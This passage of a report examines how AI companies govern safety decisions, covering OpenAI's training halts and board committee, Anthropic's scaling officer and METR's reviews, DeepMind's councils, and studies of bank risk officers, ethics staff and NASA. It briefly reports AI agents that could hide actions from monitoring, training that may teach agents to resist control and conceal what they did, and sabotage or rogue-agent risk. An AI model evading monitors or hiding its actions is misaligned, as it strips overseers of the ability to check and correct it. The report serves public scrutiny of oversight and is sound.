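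The six-day halt led to specific repairs and may have been long enough to fix a leaking test environment, but OpenAI alone judged when it was safe to resume. On October 22, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported on their pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

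OpenAI has not disclosed who ordered either halt. Its safety, security and research teams share the duty, introduced that summer, to pause individual runs after a serious alert. This gives researchers a say in whether a run they have a stake in continues, but they also know best how to shut it down.

### The board's Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee is a group of OpenAI board members led by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. It has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, according to a TechCrunch report cited by Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. The Preparedness Framework gives the committee less power. Under it, OpenAI's leadership decides, the committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

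The two descriptions may be compatible, since whoever can overrule a decision has the final say, but they could work very differently in practice. If OpenAI needs the committee's approval before every launch, the members have to look at the evidence and take a position. If a launch goes ahead unless the committee objects, the members can let it through by doing nothing.

The release of GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical, gave the committee an obvious chance to show whether its role was safety work or status. About a week later, Kolter had made no public comment on the summer's incidents, and OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's question about his view of the company's safety work. It is also unclear whether the committee had any part in cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra.

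Paul Christiano joined the committee on September 9, when he became a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent. While working at OpenAI, Christiano had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training language models. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to tell whether a model could endanger the people who made it.

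In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, though he stressed that the numbers were subjective. He fears that AI will soon do AI research by itself, so that each improvement speeds up the next. Companies also train their agents to get as much reward as they can, which may teach the agents to resist control and hide what they have done. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the danger to an acceptable level.

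Christiano's appointment helps OpenAI's reputation whether or not he changes anything, because having such a worried expert on its board makes the company look more serious about safety. He seems to have anticipated this, writing that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He also listed slowing development among the things companies can do when necessary, so he has publicly named one thing he might ask for.

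A board member can press that case more safely than an employee, since no manager at OpenAI can dismiss him for it. But Christiano does not run the tests or sit in the meetings where researchers first report a problem. If a vice president doesn't pass on a warning, or the staff who know about it are afraid to, the committee may approve a release without learning that anyone objected.

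## Safety officers and councils at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer carries out the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's frontier safety framework. The job includes approving decisions to train and release models, whereas OpenAI's head of Preparedness had no vote on releases. Google DeepMind gives similar work to councils of senior staff and has published far less about what they decide.

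### What Anthropic's officer can decide

Anthropic has given the post to cofounders who already had other large jobs. Sam McCandlish held it while he was chief technology officer, and in October 2024 Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, would succeed him. A cofounder who runs the science can deliver bad news more easily than an adviser like Miles Brundage. But Kaplan had to judge models his own researchers had built, and founders have a large financial stake in those models. OpenAI created a similar conflict when it put safety under a research vice president.

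Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8 and was still current in early December. Under it, the officer approves "relevant model development or deployment decisions", reviews major contracts, proposes changes to the policy and interprets unclear passages. The officer must also ensure that the work has enough resources. A similar duty might have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team, but Anthropic's policy specifies no amount, so outsiders could not tell if the officer neglected it.

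The officer exercises most of this power through the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The company's specialists draft an assessment of the dangers of its models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in the argument. The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the officer. They make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for training and release, and tell the board afterwards.

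The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the two. The natural reading is that both must approve, so the officer can block a release. The policy also doesn't specify who appoints or can remove the officer, and the officer's veto is weak if the chief executive can replace them.

The two cannot decide alone if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's model, though dangerous, adds little to the total danger because other companies' models are just as bad. In that case, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the board, must both approve the report. Requiring extra approval here is sensible because any company in a race can make the same argument about its rivals.

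Otherwise the Trust is mostly an informed observer. It receives each Risk Report with the internal criticism, and regular briefings on training, test results and safeguards. Since April 2026 it has also been able to demand an outside review of a report, and it must approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses. The review may be private, so the public might never learn that the Trust had used this power. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's stock market prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but considers it a good governance body and not an AI safety body.

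Staff who think the company has broken the policy can report it anonymously or under their own names. They can go to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one board member must receive it. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including unfounded ones. If a report is well founded and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly but may choose whether to tell the public. In February 2026, Anthropic added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which should help people who have noticed something odd but don't want to accuse anyone (Anthropic, 2026).

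These written powers are much fuller than those any readiness post at OpenAI has had. Their value depends on the rules the officer enforces, which Anthropic has changed eight times since September 2023.

### From a promise to a judgement

The changes below are the ones that bear most on the officer's work or on what the company has promised.

| Version | In force from | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Gave the officer more duties, made the required tests less specific and lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six |
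| 2.1 | March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Stopped requiring protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Replaced the promise to hold back models without adequate safeguards; introduced Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Confirmed that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
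| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let the Trust demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrowed the threshold for automated AI research; guaranteed full Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

Version 3.0 made the largest change. Until then, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one careful company stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) also presented the rewrite as a way to make its decisions more transparent.

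The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic conceded in the same document that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". OpenAI's clause about careless rivals is better in this respect, because it applies only after one of them has released a dangerous model.

Anthropic still makes some firm commitments. It promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, and to delay development if it is clearly ahead of everyone with a very capable model but cannot make a strong case that the model is safe. If competitors can make such a case, it promises to match them and to delay development until it does.

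The rewritten policy kept the officer's formal powers and in some respects expanded them, but it made the job harder. Under the old policy, an officer could tell the chief executive that the safeguards weren't ready and the rules forbade a release. Now the two of them decide whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and an officer who thinks they don't has to persuade the chief executive.

### What the office has done

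In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed four lapses. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It had changed its tests of how well a model works alone but had not updated the policy. In one area, its tests were not designed to show that a model was a safe distance below the danger threshold. Some evaluations left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.

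The last lapse matters most, because a test that doesn't draw out a model's full ability can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic judged that all four lapses had posed minimal risk. It promised to track compliance better but also relaxed the rules it had failed to meet, for example by doubling the evaluation interval. Relaxing them may have been right, since rushed tests are often bad. But an officer could decide after every lapse that the rule was too strict, and in this case only the officer's colleagues were in a position to object.

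The best-documented use of the policy came on May 22, 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These included filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and better protection against theft of the model. Anthropic applied them because it could no longer rule out that its model was dangerous enough to need them, as it had for earlier models, though it had not established that Opus 4 was that dangerous.

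This meets the standard suggested by the OpenAI cases because it includes a test result, a date and a product that reached customers in a different form. Kaplan was the officer at the time. Whether he had to argue for the decision is not public, and it was partly a result of the old policy, which gave engineers long notice that they would need these safeguards before a release.

Two details make Anthropic's record look somewhat worse. Eight days before the release, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill and access to steal a model. Anthropic explained that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeated the filters than from theft. That is plausible, but the change made the standard easier to meet just when it first applied.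 In August 2026 the company disclosed that its filters had had a gap for eleven months before it noticed, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An officer responsible for implementing the policy should have known about the gap sooner.

In February 2026, Anthropic also published a report that its rules did not require, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its policy required a written case about the risks of misalignment only once a model could do enough AI research by itself. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached that point, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming difficult and "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy made Risk Reports a regular duty.

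### METR's reviews of the Risk Report

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published in August 2026 and 186 pages long, raised the company's rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed some embarrassing mistakes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz picked out an accidental round of training on misaligned behaviour and a case of unrestricted agents working with sensitive resources without monitoring. He also noted how often training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI tries to avoid.

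Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models probably lacked the ability to do much harm in secret, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably catch a misaligned model before it caused a catastrophe. It rated the safeguards only "somewhat likely" to work in the worst case, where a model was misaligned everywhere without anyone knowing.

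METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to pose a high risk. They put much less weight on Anthropic's alignment training or its safeguards. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

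They were also worried about monitoring. They had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version gave them a lower opinion of the monitoring than the public evidence alone would have. So a careful outsider who read the whole public version would have been too confident in the monitoring.

An agreement based on what models cannot do doesn't last long, because each new model weakens it and the other layers have to take over. Anthropic allows for this in its policy, where it expects early safety cases to rely on limited capabilities and later ones to need evidence about a model's behaviour. METR complains that the evidence about behaviour was not ready.

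METR called its review "relatively lightweight" and worked only from the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part of the review. It cut nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but the formal outside reviews described in Anthropic's policy would not allow such a veto.

The verdict is awkward for the officer, who decides with the chief executive whether each risk assessment is adequate. They approved this one, but outside specialists thought its reasoning was poor, even though they accepted its conclusion. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had also found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Still, Anthropic kept inviting reviewers who wrote such criticism, which a company that wanted only the appearance of safety would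 be unlikely to do.

### The automated research threshold

The officer's judgement now matters most on automated research. Anthropic worries that AI could speed up the development of better AI, so that every other danger arrives sooner than anyone has prepared for. Under its policy, the threshold is met if its models could replace all of its researchers and research engineers at a comparable cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a major cause.

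"Doubling" here means making two years of ordinary progress in one year. Suppose that in a normal year a company triples both its computing power and what it gets out of each unit. Its effective computing power then grows ninefold in one year and 81-fold in two, so the pace has doubled when it grows 81-fold in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because research also needs chips and time for experiments.

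Under the July revision, Anthropic would also not count the threshold as met if AI did much of the research but other sources of progress slowed down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The company admitted that it had found the threshold difficult to define.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had far more access this time, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take much of the basis for METR's conclusions on trust.

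Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. In the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. But Anthropic's safety report for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, had judged that the model itself did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a model and the other about where the company's research is going.

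Anthropic must get a full outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that crosses this threshold. If the company has crossed it but no single model has, the duty may not apply yet. The officer settles questions of interpretation, and the officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each declare a report heavily redacted. The next report is due by mid-February 2027, and how Anthropic handles this clause will be a fair test of the office.

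The officer will face commercial pressure when deciding. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. On this reading, Anthropic has told investors that it needs AI to improve AI, which its safety policy treats as a warning sign.

### Resignations

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026. In a public letter, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to act on one's values, both inside and outside the company. He did not name a decision he thought was wrong, which makes the letter hard to assess.

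Jacob Coxon's resignation in September was blunter and drew far more attention. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and was not on the safety staff. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He thought that people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

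In the passages Nolan quotes, Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its policy. His charge is close to the company's explanation for version 3.0, which also rests on the fear that stopping alone would give the lead to someone worse. Coxon and the company mostly agree about the situation but disagree about whether it excuses continuing.

Two people still at Anthropic publicly backed parts of what he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He described the available methods as ways to nudge AI towards better behaviour.

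Their posts count partly in Anthropic's favour, because safety leaders could say such things publicly while still working there. They evidently felt free to use the policy's protection for staff who raise concerns. The posts are also testimony, from the people best placed to know, that the officer is approving models without a reliable way to align much stronger ones.

### The pause in releases

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as a sign that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did.

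The accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes a five-part law that includes outside evaluators working inside AI companies and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Amodei still thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither possible nor desirable. He presents Anthropic's recent actions as first steps towards following the proposed rules voluntarily.

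Holding back products that customers would pay for is stronger evidence of restraint than any clause in the policy. But pausing general release does not stop training, and Anthropic can still use unreleased models for its own research, which is where the automated research threshold applies. The pause also seems to have been voluntary, since the policy requires a delay only in narrow circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead over every competitor. The chief executive announced the pause, so it is unclear whether the officer asked for it, only approved it or had little to do with it. It was also unclear who ordered OpenAI's halts in training.

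### Google DeepMind's councils

At Google DeepMind, Shane Legg, a cofounder and the chief AGI scientist, holds the post closest to a readiness role. He leads the AGI Safety Council, which studies the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures. It works with the broader Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI principles. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who ran the company's responsibility work, co-chaired the broader council in 2025.

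Their formal powers come from the Frontier Safety Framework. The February 2025 version lists "critical capability levels", which are abilities that could cause severe harm without added safeguards. Google DeepMind tests its models for signs that they are approaching one. When a test finds these signs, staff write a response plan, which a governance body must approve. Before the company makes a model that has reached a critical level generally available, a governance body must also find the case for the model's safety adequate. The AGI Safety Council periodically reviews how the company is carrying out the framework.

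On paper, that is a power of approval, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks. But the framework names the two councils and a third, Google-wide one only as examples of bodies that might give approval. It does not specify which of them decides in a given case, whether the members vote, or what happens if Google's leadership disagrees. The company also judges for itself whether its safeguards pass the test. Anthropic's policy has similar gaps, but it at least names two people who must sign.

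A council of several senior people is harder to pressure than a single officer, and its work continues if a member resigns, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness team went without a head for ten months. But no single member has to answer for a bad decision. If a council approves a model with weak safeguards, outsiders cannot tell who, if anyone, argued against it.

Google let outsiders look at some of its practices when it took part, with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The study examined the danger of AI agents going rogue inside the companies that build them, but did not cover who at Google DeepMind can stop a release.

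The public record has no clear case of either council delaying, changing or refusing a Gemini model. The councils may have done all of these things in private, and a company that fixes a problem early has little reason to advertise it. By comparison, OpenAI can point to a cancelled model and Anthropic to the safeguards of May 2025. Legg's council has an eminent chairman and a place in the framework, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does more than advise until Google DeepMind publishes at least one of its decisions.

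## What studies of ethics staff and bank risk officers found

AI companies have created too few readiness posts, and disclosed too little about them, for anyone to measure their effects statistically. Researchers have studied similar jobs elsewhere for longer. Three teams interviewed people trying to make technology companies behave more ethically. Economists and sociologists have also used decades of data on banks and other employers to test whether putting someone in charge of a problem reduces it.

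### Ethics staff at technology companies

In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) used the term "ethics owners" because, in corporate jargon, whoever "owns" a project is responsible for getting it done, usually with help from several departments. They interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees, most of whom led teams and had jobs that involved ethics. They also did fieldwork, which included attending ethics owners' meetings.

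Nearly all the interviewees said outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed, which fits the view that companies create such posts for their reputation. But the ethics owners' job was to turn outside criticism into guidance that engineers and salespeople could follow, rather than do public relations. One had made the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guide for turning away troubling customers.

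It was often unclear where ethics owners belonged in the company. They could report to an executive who runs internal systems, such as the chief technical officer, or to one who handles external matters, such as the chief lawyer. At their meetings they nearly always discussed how to include some measure of ethics in annual staff reviews, because their colleagues earned promotion by launching products and raising revenue.

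Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in the United States, for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). Eleven worked on responsible AI outside their official job, and 14 worked on it alone. Several companies set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use. Some staff got their managers' attention by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, found out. Much of their influence therefore came from the risk of press coverage, so a company that journalists weren't watching had less reason to listen.

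*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) explains in more detail why a friendly reception so often led to no change. It draws on 25 interviews, four of them with machine learning staff who did not work on ethics, and about 40 hours spent at talks, conferences and webinars. The ethics staff mostly found their colleagues agreeable, but had to rely on persuasion because they could not require changes to a product before its launch.

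Three features of the companies hindered ethics staff. Product managers controlled the time and money and had launch dates to meet, so they could easily put off advice that would delay a launch. Companies also rewarded work they could measure. When ethics staff suggested tools for checking whether a model treated groups fairly, engineers asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and often there was no clear answer. Finally, ethics staff relied on personal relationships, which frequent reorganisations broke up; one doctoral student had three bosses during a three-month internship.

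A director at one large company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult the fairness team, because the company was well managed and such issues "rarely surface". Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Nothing required him to consult the fairness team, however good it may have been.

Some ethics staff did get products changed, so Ali and colleagues rejected the view that the jobs were only for show. One staff member very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. But success depended on who happened to be on the product team, so a serious problem could go unaddressed because the engineers were indifferent, even when a more curious team fixed a smaller one.

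The staff also carried personal risk. One man left a company where he had started the AI ethics work because he expected to have to blow the whistle one day and realised that nothing would protect him. He often had to tell a team to cancel a launch, though he wasn't senior enough to make that decision. Many interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds, and mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team.

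Gebru left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Google wanted her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it. The company said she had resigned, but she said it had fired her. In February 2021 Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had broken its rules on confidential files. The team continued after losing both leaders in under three months.

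Microsoft's Ethics and Society team ended more quietly. The team had helped product groups apply the company's AI principles. Platformer reported in March 2023 that it had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven after a reorganisation, and that Microsoft had then laid off the rest. Executives were pressing at the time to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which writes its AI rules, but lost people who worked alongside designers on particular products.

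The interview studies agree closely, but they share some weaknesses. Most of the people interviewed were ethics staff describing their own frustrations, and many were recruited through personal referrals. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, but many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the worst cases may be missing. None of the three teams compared products made with and without ethics staff. The studies can explain how these roles fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens or how much giving the staff more authority would help.

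### Risk officers at American banks

Banks are easier to study because there are many of them and they publish a lot about their finances and senior staff. A chief risk officer watches for dangers across the bank, such as too many loans that could go bad together. Like someone in a readiness role, the officer may have to tell better-paid colleagues to stop doing something profitable.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how strong and independent this function was at 72 large American bank holding companies between 1994 and 2009. It combines six facts:

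- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether the officer was an executive
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

Many banks had a chief risk officer but did not give the officer senior rank. With each bank counted once per year, 81% had a chief risk officer or equivalent, but the officer was an executive at only 40% and among the five highest paid at 21%. In about 69% of cases, no independent director on the risk committee had financial experience.

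They measured danger by "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of days in a year, or about 13 trading days. The average was 4.7%. When a bank scored one standard deviation higher on the index (a typical difference between banks), its tail risk the next year was 5.4% lower by one estimate and 13.2% lower by another that compared each bank with itself over time. The average fall on a bad day would shrink from 4.7% to between 4.4% and 4.1%. Banks with stronger risk functions before the 2008 financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns during it.

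The improvement is modest, and its cause is uncertain. A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and appoint a powerful risk officer, so the officer may not be the reason for the lower risk. One of the study's tests gives some support to this explanation. The banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 did not strengthen their risk functions more than other banks did afterwards, which suggests that banks do not easily change their habits. Further tests indicated that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not explain the whole result, but Ellul and Yerramilli acknowledged that the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

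Evidence from banks also favours officers with real standing. *Risk management, corporate governance and bank performance in the financial crisis* found that banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns in 2007 and 2008 than those whose officer reported to the chief executive.

### How a safety post can license more risk

In a 2017 study, Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin examined the derivatives held by the 157 largest American banks between 1995 and 2010. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a loan or a currency. According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds, such as credit derivatives and privately negotiated swaps. These banks were not more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and safer.

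That contrast makes the finding more convincing, because a bank that was just growing would probably have held more of everything. JP Morgan, the best-known example, is less useful. Its credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold between 2002, when it promoted a chief risk officer, and 2008, but the whole market was booming in those years. Banks planning to expand in risky derivatives may also have appointed a risk officer to prepare, in which case the appointment did not cause the expansion.

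The three researchers proposed two explanations, one of which concerns what risk managers wanted. Risk managers had lost influence in the 1990s, when the economy was doing well and few people feared a disaster. To show executives that they were still useful, they began to promise higher profits for a given amount of risk. New laws in the early 2000s then led banks to promote them, to show that the banks took risk seriously. Regulators expected the new officers to limit risk, but many of the officers saw derivatives as a good way to make money.

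The other explanation is that the appointment changed how everyone else behaved. Once a bank had a senior risk officer, its trading desk managers could assume that someone else was managing risk and check their own trades less carefully. The researchers called this organisational licensing, after the psychological finding that people who have done something good sometimes feel freer to do something bad. A safety post can therefore make an organisation more dangerous even if its holder is honest and competent, because the checks other people drop may have been worth more than those the holder adds.

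The bank data don't show licensing directly, because nobody observed the traders taking less care. But the interviews at technology companies found something similar in some product teams, which treated ethics as "somebody else's problem", in the words of Ali and colleagues. These teams tried to hand all of it to the ethics staff, even when only the product team understood the model well enough to fix it.

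### Why both bank findings can be true

The two studies measured different things, which may explain why they appear to contradict each other. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin looked at what happened when a bank had a chief risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli also considered the officer's rank and pay and the quality of the board's oversight. The outcomes differed too. The first study measured holdings of risky derivatives and the second measured losses on bad days, and large holdings do not always lead to large losses.

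Suppose two banks appoint risk officers and both then double their risky derivatives. At one, the officer is a senior executive who insists on limits and on contracts that offset each other, and the bank's shares fall 4% on a bad day. At the other, the officer has only the title, and the shares fall 6%. Someone counting derivatives would correctly conclude that risk officers are associated with more of them, while someone comparing bad days would correctly conclude that a stronger officer is associated with smaller losses.

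Banks with larger derivatives trading operations tended to have stronger risk functions. In a 2010 draft, Ellul and Yerramilli reported that banks with strong risk functions traded fewer derivatives during the financial crisis. In the final version, which controlled more carefully for the size of the largest banks, that link was no longer statistically significant. Their work therefore gives little reason to think that strong risk officers kept banks out of derivatives, though it suggests that banks with strong officers had somewhat smaller losses on their worst days.

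Giving a risk officer more power may lead to more risk if the officer's aim is to raise profits. Pernell said that many banks had given their risk experts "a lot more power" by making them executives. The index of bank risk functions records the officer's standing but not the officer's aims. Mikes, in *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, asked whether chief risk officers were "compliance champions" or "business partners" and noted that corporate guidelines had begun to recommend the partner role. A partner gets invited to more meetings but may be slower to tell the business to stop.

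Share prices are also a limited measure because they reflect losses to shareholders, who may expect the government to rescue a large bank. A risk officer can protect shareholders well while the bank remains a danger to everyone else. Similarly, a readiness officer who was good at preventing embarrassment but less concerned with harm to the public could protect an AI company's shareholders while the company remained dangerous.

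### Risk officers required by law

After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave researchers something closer to an experiment. It led to rules requiring banks with more than $50 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer by January 2015, and those with more than $10 billion to have a board risk committee. LeBow College of Business' *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023) summarises a study that compared banks forced to make these changes with banks that had already made them when the law passed. This comparison helps with the problem of cautious banks choosing strong officers, because the first group did not make the changes by choice.

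The required committees had no effect on risk. There was weak evidence that the required officers increased it, both on the worst days and in general. Banks used the word "risk" almost twice as often in their statements to shareholders in 2015 as in 2005, but the new requirements did not cause the increase.

The study offers two interpretations. Committees and officers may matter less than other parts of risk management, or the banks that benefit from them may already have had them. The second is plausible, because a bank with simple business may not need a dedicated risk officer. By 2008, every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer or an equivalent, so the law probably forced few large banks to create the post. An estimate based on so few banks is uncertain. Still, the study is a reason not to judge an organisation by whether it has filled a particular post.

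### Diversity managers

Dobbin also wrote *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006) with Kalev and Kelly, and its result was more encouraging for people who create such posts. It compared three ways in which employers tried to get more women and Black people into management: making somebody responsible for the goal, for instance by hiring diversity staff or forming a committee; training and evaluating managers to reduce bias; and making women and minority workers less isolated through mentoring and networks. The researchers combined survey answers on these practices with federal data on the workforces of 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002.

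Training and evaluation did the least to raise the share of white women, Black women and Black men in management. Mentoring and networks had modest effects, and assigning responsibility to a committee or staff member produced the broadest gains. Employers who had assigned responsibility also got better results from the other measures. This is probably because a manager may forget an afternoon's training, but a committee or staff member can notice six months later that a department has gone back to its old way of hiring.

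Employers who assign responsibility may simply care more about the goal, as with cautious banks. Employers also had to recall when they had adopted each practice, sometimes decades earlier. The finding still matters because Lauren Edelman had described equal-opportunity offices as symbols that employers created to look compliant. Even if many of these offices began that way, on average they seem to have done some good.

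Responsibility helped with diversity, but appointing a risk officer may have made banks riskier. Two differences might explain this. Employers could count the managers every year, so a diversity officer who achieved nothing would have trouble hiding it. A risk officer can look successful for years because a disaster has not happened yet. Risk officers could also earn credit for doing the opposite of their job, since approving a profitable trade pleased nearly everyone, and diversity officers had no easy way to do the same. Kalev and colleagues did not test this comparison.

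### NASA's safety office

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam had damaged the wing at launch. In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam.

The shuttle programme provided most of the funding for its own safety staff, which the board thought weakened their independence. The safety staff attended the meetings where engineers and managers discussed the foam strike, but they accepted the analysis when they should have questioned it. Programme managers were worried about the schedule and did not pursue engineers' requests for pictures of the damage.

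NASA had received a similar warning 17 years earlier. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created an office at its headquarters, but the Columbia board found that the office lacked that authority and that safety work still relied on programmes and local centres for funding.

The Columbia board recommended giving NASA's headquarters safety office its own budget and direct control over the shuttle's safety staff. It also recommended a separate engineering authority, with no responsibility for cost or schedule, to decide on exceptions to technical requirements. An accident investigation can't show how much these changes would have helped, because it starts with a failure and works backwards. NASA's safety staff had been just as dependent on the programme during many successful flights.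 But the board could read internal records and question everyone involved, which no outsider has been able to do for most AI releases.

### Which conditions mattered

The best statistical evidence is for high standing within the organisation, although it comes mostly from banks and the effect is moderate. Access to the board probably helps for the same reason it would have helped at NASA, where safety staff had to challenge the people who paid for their work. The evidence for independent funding is weaker, but it is hard to see how a safety team can do its job if managers whose projects it might delay can cut its budget. OpenAI's Superalignment team had a similar problem with computing power.

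The officer's aims matter as much as the officer's power, and they depend partly on who is in charge. Bushman, Dey and Smith (2017) classified bank chief executives as materialistic or not by whether they owned expensive cars, boats and houses. Banks run by materialistic chief executives had weaker risk functions, and a bank's risk function weakened when a materialistic chief executive replaced a less materialistic one. So a good arrangement may last only as long as the chief executive who wanted it stays, unless the board or the law protects it.

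Formal vetoes have less evidence behind them than their popularity suggests. Rakova and colleagues presented their early findings at a workshop, and one of the resulting recommendations was to let people at several levels of a company veto a project. The interviews help explain why ethics staff would want this. But none of the statistical studies measured whether an officer had a veto, so they don't show whether a veto works better than high rank and a direct line to the board.

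### How far the comparison with AI companies carries

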